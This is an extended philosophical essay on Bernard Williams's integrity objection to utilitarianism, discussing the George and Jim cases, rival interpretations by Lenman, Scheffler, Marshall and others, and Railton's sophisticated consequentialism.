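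Williams may underrate the charge a little. People can ask whether a reaction is a moral judgement or just nerves without becoming utilitarians. A medical student who feels faint at her first operation does not conclude that surgery is wrong. Jim could ask himself how he would feel if another traveller offered to shoot one of the prisoners in his place. If he would be relieved, he does not really believe that nobody should accept the offer, but just does not want to do it himself. Williams does allow that the charge can make someone consider how serious their objection is, and for some people in Jim's position this might be enough to change their minds.

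His 1976 essay addresses a harsher version of the reproach, that a man who refuses is looking after his own virtue at other people's expense. Williams argues that if the critics mean only that the man had moral reasons for choosing the worse outcome, they are just repeating that he is not a utilitarian. He thinks they are criticizing the man's motive, and accusing him of caring more about his image of himself as a good person than about the people he could help.

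People can have this motive whatever their moral views. A man who dies bravely doing what he takes to be his duty, when staying at home would have been more useful, may be a fool, but that does not make him self-indulgent. A utilitarian who abandons someone who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare, may well be self-indulgent if he is really in love with the idea of himself as a benefactor. Williams compares a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts to keep up his image of himself as a great Tristan.

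Williams denies that integrity is a motive at all, though it can sound like a self-regarding motive of this kind. He is not even sure that it is a virtue. Generosity makes people want to help, and courage enables them to do difficult things they have other reasons to do, but integrity does neither. Someone with integrity acts from the dispositions that are most deeply their own, and thinks about whatever those dispositions are concerned with. A generous woman, for example, thinks about the neighbour who needs help rather than about her own generosity. Someone who set out to act from integrity itself would have only themselves to think about.

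Williams denies that Solzhenitsyn's "not through me", which Glover had criticized, is a principle or expresses any particular motive. Anyone who says it must have some other reason for refusing. One person is afraid of being polluted, which may be a sort of cowardice. Another is too proud to let anyone make him do something he would not otherwise mind doing. A third has a horror of killing and also refuses to let other people's threats decide what he does. Williams thinks the criticism is fair to some of these people and unfair to others.

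Williams also answers those who compare feelings like Jim's to the guilt of a lapsed Catholic who has missed Mass. The lapsed Catholic can treat his guilt as a leftover because he wants to be free of all the Church's claims, whereas Jim does not want to be free of his horror of killing. Utilitarians don't want him to lose it either, since people who find killing easy are dangerous. They want him to keep feeling it in general but ignore it now. Williams sees no reason to think that such dispositions can last in someone who must set them aside whenever a calculation requires it.

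Utilitarians often reply that a refusal would be the wrong act of a good man. Williams does not think this helps them much. Suppose it is good that Jim is the sort of person who cannot shoot a bound prisoner, and that any such person would refuse. He has not reasoned badly for a man of his kind, and we would not want to bring children up to be different. A utilitarian who still calls his refusal wrong has to say that the world is better for containing people who sometimes reach the wrong answer about what they ought to do. This position is consistent, though it sounds strange. A general may be glad that his soldiers find it hard to retreat, while knowing that they will one day hold a position they should have left.

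Williams shows that people who refuse to do terrible things need not be self-indulgent, but it is harder to acquit Jim of self-indulgence if he refuses. If he is thinking about the nineteen, he should shoot. If he is thinking about the twentieth, he has no reason to refuse, because that man will die anyway and would rather have had the chance of being one of the nineteen. So it is unclear whom Jim is thinking about, if not himself. Perhaps he is thinking about what he would be doing to the man in front of him. "I can't do that to him" is about both of them, like "I can't lie to her". But the man has begged Jim to accept the offer, so Jim cannot claim to be refusing for his sake. Williams himself remarks that the prisoners are quite right to have no interest in Jim's integrity.

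### Does it matter that the answer isn't obvious?

Williams says that utilitarians will regard their answers to the two cases as obviously right. He adds that even someone who came to think Jim should shoot might well wonder whether this was obvious. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard later also said that utilitarians are committed to finding the answer obvious, whereas few people can imagine being in Jim's place without feeling some sense of a dilemma.

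Lenman, who is not a utilitarian either, thinks this is a bad argument. In its simplest form it has two premises: it is obvious that if utilitarianism is true, Jim should shoot, and it is not obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams seems to conclude from these that utilitarianism is false. Lenman compares this with an argument about Daisy. It is obvious that if Daisy is in love with you, she often thinks about you, but it is not obvious that she often thinks about you. It does not follow that she isn't in love with you. You may be unsure whether she often thinks about you because you are unsure whether she loves you. Similarly, the reason it is not obvious that Jim should shoot may be that it is not obvious that utilitarianism is true.

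The argument would be stronger with the added premise that if utilitarianism is true, it is obviously true. But there is no reason to believe this, since many able philosophers reject the theory. Another way to repair the argument is to change the first premise to say that if utilitarianism is true, it is obvious that Jim should shoot. The conclusion then follows, but the new premise is implausible for the same reason. A theory can be true without being obviously true, in which case its consequences need not be obvious either. Lenman acknowledges that Fred Feldman made essentially this criticism in 1984.

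Lenman adds that the answer should not be obvious even to a convinced utilitarian, because the deaths in the square are only the first consequences. If nineteen more people live, they will have children and affect other people in ways nobody can predict, for better or worse. Lenman thinks utilitarianism therefore gives no guidance at all in any real case of this sort. This is a serious problem for utilitarians, but it is not specific to Jim's case. The same uncertainty would arise if he had to decide whether to pull a drowning child out of a river, a decision hardly anyone finds difficult.

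Lenman is right about the logic, but he deals with only one of the two ways a decision can be hard. I may be unsure what to do, or I may be sure and still find it terrible to do. A taxpayer who cannot work out which form to fill in is unsure but not in agony, whereas Jim might be certain that he ought to shoot and still be sick afterwards. *On the Wrong Track*, a paper on moral psychology, interprets Williams as saying that the choice ought to be agonizing even if shooting is right. Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, similarly argues that the objection is about whether it is rational for Jim to be torn when a moral theory already settles what he should do.

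Most people seem to be torn. *On the Wrong Track* cites experiments in which people who judged it right to sacrifice one person to save more showed greater activity in the insula, a part of the brain that the experimenters tentatively linked to repugnance. Another experiment found that such judgements were followed by strong emotional reactions, measured by skin conductance, and a third found that the judgements were closely associated with guilt. By contrast, some patients with brain damage find these choices easy.

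These findings do not show that Jim would be right to feel torn. A utilitarian can say that evolution and upbringing have given people a strong and very useful aversion to killing, and that we should expect overriding it to hurt. So the utilitarian can explain Jim's distress and even approve of it in general. But this explanation treats the distress as a side effect of good training, whereas Jim, if he is like most people, will think he is distressed because he has killed a man.

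## What the two cases are meant to show

Williams draws his main argument from George and Jim in a few pages of Smart and Williams, and philosophers still disagree about what that argument is. He does not number its steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. For a utilitarian, the right decision is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall, counting every satisfaction the agent can affect.
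2. Much of that satisfaction depends on what other people want and what they are going to do. So other people's projects largely settle what the agent must decide.
3. The agent's own commitments enter the calculation only as some satisfactions among many, and the others may outweigh them.
4. But a commitment is part of what a person's life is about, and people's actions are fully their own because they flow from such commitments.
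5. So someone who drops a commitment whenever the calculation goes against it becomes cut off from their actions and from the convictions behind them.
6. It is absurd to demand this of anyone.

Williams concludes that utilitarians cannot coherently describe how people's actions are related to their projects.

### How the steps fit together

Williams calls a utilitarian's decisions "a function of all the satisfactions" within the agent's reach, and he means this almost mathematically. Suppose a choice affects n people, and sᵢ(a) is the satisfaction person i gets if the agent does a. The agent must choose the act with the highest total, S(a) = s₁(a) + s₂(a) + … + sₙ(a). The agent's own satisfaction is one of the n terms.

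Suppose Nora has spent years campaigning against a casino in her town. It is going to open anyway, and the owner offers to pay for a children's clinic if she appears in his advertisements. In invented units, the clinic would do 50 units of good, the advertisements would do 10 of harm by attracting gamblers, and Nora would lose 15 by helping a business she has fought. Appearing is better than refusing by 25, so a utilitarian will tell her to appear. Then the owner decides to pay only for a smaller clinic, worth 20. Appearing is now worse than refusing by 5, so the utilitarian will tell her to refuse. If the owner's accountant persuades him to restore the money, the utilitarian's advice will change back, even though Nora's opinion of casinos has stayed the same throughout.

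A utilitarian can reply that what anybody ought to do depends on circumstances. A sailor has to alter course when the wind shifts, and nobody thinks this threatens his integrity. This seems a fair reply to anyone who objects only that outside events settle the decision. Williams stresses that the events come from other people's projects, but Nora would be in much the same position if the clinic depended on the weather. The argument therefore relies less on where the pressure comes from than on how Nora has to treat her own commitment when she responds to it.

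A utilitarian will say that the calculation already gives her commitment its proper weight, because the sum includes the 15 units. Williams thinks this is a reasonable answer for many projects. Someone who was looking forward to the last strawberries, for example, has little reason to complain if they go to a sick neighbour who would enjoy them more. But Williams thinks this answer cannot be adequate for a project on which a person has built their life, and that there may be no adequate answer at all.

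Increasing the 15 would not help. Williams expects utilitarians to say that abandoning a central commitment is very disagreeable and that they have set the figure too low. He replies that once people are prepared to look at their commitment in this way, the argument is over in any serious case. A big enough clinic will outweigh a commitment worth 15, and a hospital will outweigh one worth 500. Nora would have to think of her opposition to the casino as something with a numerical value, and Williams doubts that she could do this and still oppose the casino in the way she did.

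### The channel and the meaning of integrity

Williams says that utilitarians make the agent into a channel between everyone's projects, including the agent's own, and the decision with the best results. An official who counts the votes in a referendum is a channel of this kind. She may have voted, and her vote counts as much as anyone else's, but the result she announces is not her decision.

Nobody thinks that counting votes damages the official's integrity. If she voted against building a new prison and lost, she can announce the result and still object to it. But a utilitarian also has to act on the result of the calculation, as if the official had to build the prison herself. Williams objects to requiring people to carry out that result as though it were their own decision.

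Someone might care most about producing the best outcome, and the utilitarian decision would then come from their own deepest conviction. The comparison with a channel fits such a person less well than it fits people like George, who have other commitments.

Williams calls the demand that someone step aside from a commitment "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". To explain the literal sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a dictionary that lists "entireness, wholeness" before honesty. The word comes from the Latin *integer*, meaning untouched or intact. The demand threatens to separate a person's actions from the concerns that make them who they are. George could take the laboratory job, tell everyone exactly why, and still lose his integrity in this sense.

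In a footnote, Williams adds an idea he traces to Socrates, that courage is especially connected with keeping a clear sense of what one regards as most important. He is less friendly to humility. He says Christians had reason to value it because it meant submitting to God, but without God, any humility beyond a correct estimate of oneself can only mean submitting to other people and their projects. This harsh view shows why he is suspicious of utilitarian self-denial. He thinks a man who gave up his own plans whenever other people's plans would do more good would have nothing of his own left to give up, though many readers would admire him.

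It is less clear whether a person can lose integrity. Marshall thinks Williams means a feature of all agents, not a trait like courage that people have to different degrees. Anyone who deliberates from motives that last over time has it, and only someone with wildly unstable motives would lack it. On this account, Jim would still have his integrity after shooting the prisoner. But then "attack" has to mean that utilitarians reason as if people had no integrity, not that they destroy it. The encyclopedia treats integrity as the ability to initiate one's own actions and be more than a conduit for other people's purposes, which a person could presumably lose. Williams's wording fits the second account better, since he speaks of alienating people from their actions and, elsewhere in the essay, of losing one's integrity.

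### Are the cases counterexamples?

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare, who defended a form of utilitarianism, treated the cases as counterexamples to utilitarianism. On this reading, Williams argues that utilitarians tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, that these answers are wrong, and that utilitarianism is therefore false.

The text gives some support for this. Williams says that many of us would wonder whether the utilitarian answer about George could possibly be right, and he later says that it is wrong. But he thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, and a case that one expects the theory to get right would be an odd choice of counterexample. This does not quite refute Hare's reading, because a wrong answer about George would be enough to refute utilitarianism.

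The order of the essay is better evidence against reading George's case as a counterexample. Williams gives his verdict on George after the argument about commitments, and says that the utilitarian solution would be wrong "viewed from this perspective". So he infers from his account of commitments that George should refuse. Someone using the case as a counterexample would have to start from that verdict.

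In his "Replies" (1995), written for a collection of essays on his philosophy, Williams said that he had not been trying to disprove a theory by counterexample, though much of the discussion had assumed he was. If the stories of George and Jim have a resonance, he wrote in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "it is not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition". He had wanted to ask readers what they thought, whether it seemed like that to them, and what, if anything, they wanted to do with the notion of integrity.

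He also explained in the "Replies" why he used such examples. He admitted that they are very schematic, but thought they can remind people how unreal a theory is. He considered a theory frivolous if it makes no room for anyone's experience, including that of the philosopher who wrote it, and stupid if it represents an impoverished kind of experience and holds that up as the rational norm.

Williams's 1973 essay supports his 1995 account of what he was doing. In the essay, he says that the question is not only whether the answers are right or obvious, but also what sort of considerations go into finding them.

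His disclaimer has a drawback, however. If the cases are counterexamples, the argument depends on the premise that George ought to refuse, and Smart, who distrusts particular moral judgements that clash with his principle, would deny it. If they are invitations to reflect, Smart can reflect and report that the cases do seem to him as utilitarianism describes them. Williams could then only reply that Smart's experience is impoverished, and Smart might reasonably ask how Williams knows that.

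### Do utilitarians expect too much?

Many readers have read Williams as complaining that utilitarians expect too much of people. Marshall attributes this reading to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), and Elizabeth Ashford defends a version of it in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000). On this view, people's commitments are so central to who they are that it is unreasonable to make them give up those commitments for the general good.

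Williams does say that the demand is absurd. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, his 1976 essay on ground projects, he argues that it can become unreasonable to expect people to sacrifice, for the impartial good, what makes them want to go on living. That sounds like a complaint about how much people have to sacrifice.

George and Jim are strange examples for showing that utilitarianism demands too much sacrifice. George would be better off in many ways if he took the job, since he would have a salary and his children would suffer less. Jim has to do one terrible thing and can then return to his botanical work. A much better example would be a woman who had to give away nearly everything she earned, every year until she died. Williams knew of this objection and set it aside as a separate problem.

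Scheffler saw another difficulty. Nearly every moral theory requires people to sacrifice their projects if things get bad enough. If Williams objects to this, he objects to every view except complete egoism, on which people may always put themselves first. So Scheffler looked for a more specific objection. People care about their own projects from their own point of view, and how much they care does not depend on how those projects would rank impartially. Yet utilitarians let a project matter morally only as much as its impartial rank allows. Scheffler's remedy was to let people give their own projects some extra weight.

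Marshall thinks Scheffler still misses the point by focusing on what people have to do, when Williams is concerned with how they are supposed to think. Marshall appeals to another case from the 1976 essay, in which a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he has had "one thought too many". An impartial theory might well require him to save her, which is what he wants to do anyway. Marshall thinks the theory would still threaten his integrity, even though he would not have to give anything up.

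This is a good argument against the simplest version of the reading, but it is slightly unfair to Scheffler, who describes the problem partly in terms of how people have to regard their own concerns. It also assumes that the rescuer's case belongs to the 1973 objection. Williams wrote it three years later and aimed it at moral theories in general, so it may be a separate objection.

This reading of Williams relies most on its last step, that it is absurd to demand that people set their commitments aside, and this step seems the weakest. It is not absurd to expect a concert pianist to risk her hands pulling a child out of a burning car, even if her life is built around the piano. Ashford makes a similar reply to Williams, arguing that any plausible theory will require people to put commitments aside in emergencies. To answer her, a defender of the reading would have to say how much sacrifice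 is too much, and Williams offers no way of measuring that.

### Can a utilitarian have commitments?

On a different reading, Williams is making a claim about psychology. He asks how a person could come to regard a project on which he has built his life as one satisfaction among others, "and a dispensable one". The important word may be "regard". The trouble would then begin before George takes any job, as soon as he starts to see his opposition to chemical weapons in this way. The argument has two premises:

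1. People cannot be committed to a project if they regard it impartially or as dispensable.
2. People who accept utilitarianism regard all their projects impartially and as dispensable.

It follows that people who accept utilitarianism cannot have commitments.

Someone who regards a project impartially gives it no extra value for being their own. A father who did this would want his daughter to do well at school exactly as much as he wanted every other child to. Someone who regards a project as dispensable treats dropping it as a real option, rather than just being able to imagine it. A happily married man can answer a silly question about how much money it would take to make him leave his wife, but if he started thinking seriously about the figure, he would be treating his marriage as dispensable.

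This reading explains why Williams can think that Jim should probably shoot. Jim can have a real commitment against killing and still kill in an emergency, provided he had not been treating killing as one of his ordinary options. The reading also fits what Williams says earlier in the essay about people who find certain acts unthinkable, meaning that they would not consider doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly warns against taking this too far, since Williams does not say that George or Jim must find the utilitarian course unthinkable.

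Both premises are open to doubt. A cellist may know that she would sell her cello to pay for her son's operation, and may even have looked up what it is worth. It seems wrong to say that she was never committed to music. Perhaps she would give up music only for something else she loves, while a utilitarian has to be willing to give it up for any slight gain in total utility. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, which makes the first premise less clear-cut than the argument requires.

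The second premise assumes that people who accept utilitarianism also think like utilitarians when they make decisions. Smart denies that they must. He separates what justifies an act from what should motivate it, and allows that people will often do more good by acting spontaneously. Williams replies in the next part of the essay that a utilitarian's only interest in knowing which acts are right is to decide what to do. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, he argues, then a utilitarian should decide by asking which act will have the best consequences, and this is advice about how to think. But people can have a clear aim and do better by not thinking about it. Someone with insomnia knows that she wants to sleep, and also knows that checking whether she is asleep will keep her awake.

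Even if both premises are true, a utilitarian can accept the conclusion. She can say that people would be better off without attachments they refuse to reconsider no matter how much others would gain. The argument would then show a drawback of her view without refuting it.

To refute her, Williams would have to show that her view is inconsistent, and he does say that utilitarians cannot describe these matters coherently. But he would also need to claim that utilitarians must tell everyone to accept utilitarianism and that they must tell everyone to have commitments, so that they would be telling people to do two incompatible things. Williams gives some support for the second claim by suggesting that committed people may turn out to be happier. But utilitarians tell people to produce the most happiness overall, not to make themselves as happy as possible, and a doctor with no attachments might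 produce more happiness overall because she is free to go wherever there is an epidemic. It might be a disaster if everybody lived like her, but a utilitarian has to ask only what will happen if she does, given how other people actually live.

### Losing sight of the agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a more ambitious argument to Williams. Every action is a particular person's, and people make practical decisions in the first person. It doesn't matter who asks what caused a war, but someone deciding whether to take a job is asking "What shall I do?", and the answer has to connect with that person's own concerns. On this reading, a utilitarian who treats people as points in a causal network, to be used to produce the best outcome, has lost the idea of a person doing anything at all.

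The encyclopedia develops this by asking what would happen if people could not have ground projects of their own. If some people kept theirs, they could manipulate the rest. If nobody kept any, and everyone served only the impartial good, people would cease to be separate agents and become one large agent with many bodies, more like a swarm of bees than a group of people cooperating.

Łukomska (2022), in *Moralność wyalienowana* ("Alienated Morality"), reads Williams in a similar way. She argues that he objects less to what utilitarians recommend than to their assumptions about how a person's identity is related to their actions. She therefore thinks his criticism still applies, despite utilitarians' many revisions to their theory since 1973. If she is right, a utilitarian who changed the advice to George but kept those assumptions would not have answered Williams.

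Williams's later work supports this reading. He mocked Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" and argued that nobody can step completely outside their own life and judge all their projects and affections from there. Those projects and affections give people reasons to live, so someone who had stepped outside all of them would have nothing left to judge with.

The encyclopedia raises the natural objection that Williams exaggerates. People have always asked each other "How would you like it?", and they can consider the question without taking up the point of view of the universe. The entry suggests that Williams would accept this ordinary impartiality as one consideration among several, with no fixed rule about when it should outweigh the others. He would object only to making it the standard for judging the rest. This position is sensible, but it makes his charge less dramatic.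 If people can look at things impartially some of the time and remain agents, it is hard to see why doing so more often, or even always, should stop them from being agents.

This reading depends mostly on the fourth step, that people's actions are their own because they flow from their commitments. It requires this step to mean that without such commitments there would be no actions, which seems false. A civil servant who carries out a policy she dislikes still acts. She chooses her words, worries about the deadline and could resign. A convinced utilitarian who moves from one famine to the next also asks herself what to do, though her answer gives no special weight to her own interests. Williams's words suggest a weaker claim. He says that utilitarians alienate a man from *his actions*, which would make no sense if the man no longer acted.

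### The reasons that commitments give

Marshall rejects the complaint that utilitarians expect too much and the claim that nobody has reason to do what an impartial theory says. He attributes the second view to Sophie Grace Chappell, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry. She connects the integrity objection with Williams's later thesis that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what they already care about could lead them to do it. On that thesis, an impartial demand unconnected to anything George cared about would give him no reason to obey it.

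Marshall thinks this is more than Williams needs. Jim plainly has a reason to save nineteen people, and an impartial theory can identify it. But the theory cannot make him ignore the reasons that come from his commitment against killing. Marshall takes the objection to be about authority. For someone with other commitments, utilitarianism is at most one commitment among them, and it has no special authority over how much the others count.

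He uses a restaurant menu to explain the difference between a commitment and an ordinary desire. A diner who fancies both the schnitzel and the carbonara can choose one and lose little, because either will give him a nice dinner. For someone who is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, the schnitzel's good taste hardly counts as a reason to order it, so her concern for animals does not have to outweigh it. A commitment does not always settle the choice in this way, since commitments can conflict, but a person who has one cannot treat it as irrelevant.

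Marshall finds the same idea in Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*. The Greek commander Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. He may decide that he must do it and never change his mind, and still be in agony afterwards. His duty to his daughter does not disappear when he decides to act against it. If it were only a factor in a calculation, he would have no reason to regret a correct decision.

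Of these readings, this one best fits Williams's disagreement with utilitarians about George and his agreement with them about Jim. It also fits his closing advice that people facing such decisions should first try to understand their reactions and deeply held projects, rather than discount them or just add them to the sum.

But Marshall's definition of commitments leaves out some of the people Williams was writing about. Marshall says that commitments are judgements about right and wrong, and he contrasts them with desires for oneself. Williams's list of things people can be committed to includes a career, their own genius and the pursuit of danger. A racing driver who lives for danger need not think he is doing anything ethically important. Marshall's narrower definition does make the objection more persuasive, since it is easier to believe that George's convictions have authority than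 that the driver's love of speed does.

George may also have a reason to refuse the job without having a good enough one. Marshall presents the objection as a description of how people with commitments deliberate, and a utilitarian could accept that description. She could agree that George is bound to hesitate, that he is not irrational to do so, and that he would regret taking the job, but she would still say that he should take it. To refute her, Williams would have to show that George's commitment gives him a reason whose strength does not depend on the good it does, and that this reason is strong enough to justify the harm his refusal would do to other people. Williams tells George to try to understand his reactions, but does not say what George should do if he understands them perfectly and his children are still suffering.

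## A utilitarian with commitments of their own

Ruth trained as a nurse because nurses seemed to do a lot of good. When she learned that she could do more by organising vaccinations, she left nursing, and she has since moved country three times for the same reason. She is not suppressing some other ambition. Her life is about doing as much good as she can for whoever needs it, so doing good is a commitment in Williams's sense.

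In George's place, Ruth would take the laboratory job. She loathes chemical weapons because of the harm they do, and they will do less harm if she gets the job instead of the rival. Williams contrasts a man's own decision with the one the utilitarian calculation requires, but for Ruth these are the same decision. The title of Spencer Carr's early reply to Williams, *The Integrity of a Utilitarian* (1976), fits her well.

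Williams points out that a project like Ruth's would be vacuous if nobody wanted anything else. This means that not everyone could be like Ruth, but it leaves open whether some people could. A firefighter's work is serious even though she would have nothing to do in a town without fires.

Someone might still suspect that Ruth cares about total welfare but not about any particular person. *The Alienation Objection*, an online discussion of how utilitarians might respond, describes a "subsumption strategy" on which direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian's motivation. On this account, Ruth cares about each feverish child for their own sake, and adds up welfare only because she cannot help them all. This makes her much more likeable, though her mother may still want Ruth to care a little more about her than about other people's mothers.

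Ruth shows that a person can live by the utilitarian principle without losing her integrity. But Williams asked how a man could regard a project he had built his life on as dispensable, and Ruth's example doesn't answer that question for George, because she built her life on something else. She chose freely to live by the principle, but that doesn't make the sacrifice it demands of George a free choice. A utilitarian who says that George ought to have been more like Ruth is repeating the demand Williams objected to.

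### Railton's two husbands

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton asks whether people who accept consequentialism can go on loving particular people and caring about particular causes, as most people do. His first example is John, who is very attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so. He knows Anne's needs better than anyone, and his affection for her makes helping her no great burden. Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear this, because she might have hoped that he did it partly for her.

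People who aren't consequentialists can talk like this too. Railton also describes Helen, who supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved the help and that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her. Lisa may find this cold, even though Helen is talking about duty and fairness rather than good results. Railton thinks it would not be enough to tell such people to give closeness more weight in their moral reasoning, because the problem is how they see their friends and families.

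The second husband, Juan, says that he loves his wife, Linda, that he even likes her, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. He offers a general defence only when a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. He says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who had the greatest need. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out. But he accepts that he cannot always put his family first.

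Juan does not usually do things for Linda because they are morally right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what Juan would do if things were otherwise. He compares Juan to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells the player to think less about the score and more about the tennis. The player comes to love the game for its own sake and plays better, but he would have dropped the new approach if he had started to lose more often.

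Railton argues that love can be real even if it depends on a condition like this, because "strength is not the same as structure". Caring about someone for their own sake means having reasons to help them that do not derive from some other aim. These reasons need not outweigh all others. If they had to, nobody could be committed to both a husband and a child, since both will sometimes need help at the same time and only one can come first.

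Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton has misplaced the problem, which they think lies in the conditions that govern a relationship as well as in the motives of the people in it. Suppose two colleagues have lunch together every day and enjoy each other's company, but one would lose interest if the other changed jobs. Although he never thinks about this over lunch, most people would hesitate to call it a close friendship. Linda might also feel she has less than she thought if Juan's devotion depends on its being good for the world.

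Railton responds to this kind of worry in a footnote, saying critics must show that the particular condition would spoil the relationship. Many good marriages depend on moral conditions. A woman may leave her husband when she discovers he has been robbing pensioners, and nobody concludes that she never loved him. But she leaves because of something he did, whereas Juan might have to reconsider his marriage because of a famine. How much this should trouble Linda depends on how bad the famine would have to be.

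### A standard for acts and a way of deciding

Railton uses Juan to separate two views that people often confuse. Subjective consequentialists propose a decision procedure, in which people facing any choice should try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it. Objective consequentialists propose a criterion of rightness, by which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent comes to choose it.

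Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead a life that meets the criterion and will use whatever habits of thought help. Juan seems to be one. Railton is a consequentialist but not a utilitarian, because he counts knowledge, autonomy and several other things as good in themselves. A utilitarian can also distinguish the criterion from the habits of thought that help someone meet it.

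Calculating sometimes does harm. A timid employee may know that she will lose her nerve if she stops to consider whether to ask for a raise. A person who tried to calculate everything would also have to calculate how long to spend on each decision, then how long to spend on that calculation, and so on. Sensible people avoid this regress by habitually giving some choices more time than others.

Railton gives a stronger example, in which Juan and Linda have jobs in different places and normally see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, so he makes an extra trip to see her. He does this although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt.

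Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing but may still have the character he ought to have. Suppose Juan makes ten such trips in his life, and each does 20 units less good than the donation would have done, for a total loss of 200 units. A man cool enough to stay at home every time would avoid this loss, but suppose he would also be more cynical and self-centred, and do 500 units less good in the rest of his life. Juan then does 300 units more good overall, even though he knowingly acts wrongly ten times.

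Some consequentialists would avoid this result by calling an act right if it comes from the most useful character a person could have. Railton refuses. When he calls the trip wrong, he means only that Juan could have done something better, not that the trip has no merit or that anyone should blame Juan. He also suspects that people who think the trip is right are really reacting to the sort of man who would stay at home and write the cheque.

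### What George should do, and how he should think

By the utilitarian criterion, George should take the job. On the invented figures used earlier, accepting is better than refusing by 65, however he reasons about it. But he should also have the habits of thought that would lead him to do the most good over his whole life, and these might not lead him to the right answer here. Salary and flattery may affect the judgement of chemists who weigh up each offer, so those who refuse even to consider weapons work may do more good overall. If so, George should be someone who would turn the job down without thinking, even though turning this one down would be wrong, much as Juan is wrong to get on the train.

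However, George has some time to decide, and the older chemist has already told him what will probably happen if he refuses. A habit of not thinking about consequences would do harm here. If George were like Juan, he would hate the weapons for what they do to people, but he would realise that refusing would lead to more of them, and he would probably accept the job with regret.

George might also find that the job conflicts with his commitment less than he had supposed. If he mainly wants the world to have fewer chemical weapons, he can serve that aim by keeping the rival out of the laboratory. The job conflicts only with his wish to have no part in making them. Williams's argument is much stronger if George has built his life on this second wish.

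Railton adds that the burden of negative responsibility depends partly on how society is organised. After a flood, people all over a country may have to drop what they are doing and help if there is no organised disaster relief, but they would mostly get in the way of a good public service. If George's government paid for childcare and gave decent support to the unemployed, his family might do as well without the job as with it, and the case for accepting would shrink from 65 to 35. This does not help George much if he has to decide before such reforms could be made.

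In a late footnote, Railton makes a concession that is more relevant to George's case. Doing the right thing may sometimes mean acting against a person or project that one could not go against "without devastating the self". Railton says that it may then be more reasonable, from the agent's own standpoint, to do something else, even though it would still be morally wrong. So if taking the job would devastate George, Railton could agree with Williams that George has good enough reason to refuse. They would disagree only about whether refusing was morally wrong. Railton is therefore a good deal closer to Williams than the story of Juan suggests.

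### Williams on deciding

Railton's distinction is close to Smart's between justifying an act and motivating it, which Williams had already attacked in his book with Smart. If Williams is right that the criterion must also be the question people ask when deciding, Juan has a problem. He is standing on the platform and knows that the well would do more good. If he can simply disregard this, it is hard to see in what sense he accepts the criterion.

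Williams allows that a utilitarian can follow rules of thumb to save time, and explains them by what he calls the gas bill model. A gas company posts a few bills that are too small to be worth sending, because it would cost more to stop the machine and find them than to post them. But once a clerk has taken out such a bill and read it, the company has already paid for the stop, and there is no point in posting the bill. Juan seems to be in the clerk's position, since he has already worked out that the trip is not the best use of the money.

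Railton can reply that Juan's devotion is not a way of saving time. If it disappeared whenever he noticed a better use for the fare, it would not be devotion, and he would probably do less good over his life. This explains why Juan gets on the train, but it does not give him a reason to. If he told himself that men like him do more good in the long run, he would sound like John. He would also be mistaken, because Railton stipulates that staying at home this once would not change his character. So he acts out of love and against his own moral view. Many people sometimes do this, but it is odd in someone Railton presents as a model.

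Williams also doubts that people can combine the two attitudes. He says that nobody can be spontaneous while reassuring himself that his spontaneity is for the best, and jokes that if spontaneity turns out to be useful, utilitarians can doubtless organise some. This is a little unfair, because an actor who took a part for the money can still lose herself in it while performing, as long as she isn't thinking about her fee at the time.

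Williams has a more serious worry about what would happen if utilitarian thinking spread. A utilitarian must always take the least bad step that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes, and the utilitarian must do something worse each time to stop him. For example, if the captains in Jim's part of the world learned that visitors always accept such offers, the next one might tell his guest to shoot ten. Williams thinks that such conflicts stay limited only if people are firmly disposed to stop short of doing everything that seems necessary to prevent the worst, even when holding back may have bad consequences.

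Williams accepts that this is an argument about consequences. If it is sound, utilitarians have reason to want people not to think like utilitarians. They can retreat to the claim that people should have whatever habits of mind are best for the world. Williams says that utilitarianism's fate is "to usher itself from the scene", and that the position left over does not deserve to be called utilitarianism. He leaves readers to discuss whether this makes utilitarianism unacceptable, or means only that nobody ought to accept it.

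### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick partly accepted this idea. He thought that a utilitarian might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that most people might do better to follow ordinary moral rules. In *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Sidgwick in a posthumous collection, Williams (2009) examines the split this creates between the theory and the people who live by other rules. A few enlightened people might know the truth and manage everyone else, which is an unattractive idea. Or each person might be a theorist at some times and an ordinary human being at others, as Juan could be a consequentialist when talking to his friend in the evening and a husband when at the station.

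Williams thinks the second arrangement does not work either. Sidgwick's theorist has to treat people's dispositions as devices that produce useful behaviour, and work out what each is worth. But Juan's love is also a way of seeing things. Because he loves Linda, her low spirits strike him as important, and he would have to stop seeing them that way to regard his love as a device that makes him take the train to see her. He could perhaps do this briefly by relying on the other things he cares about, but he could not do it with everything he cares about at once, because he would have nothing left to judge with.

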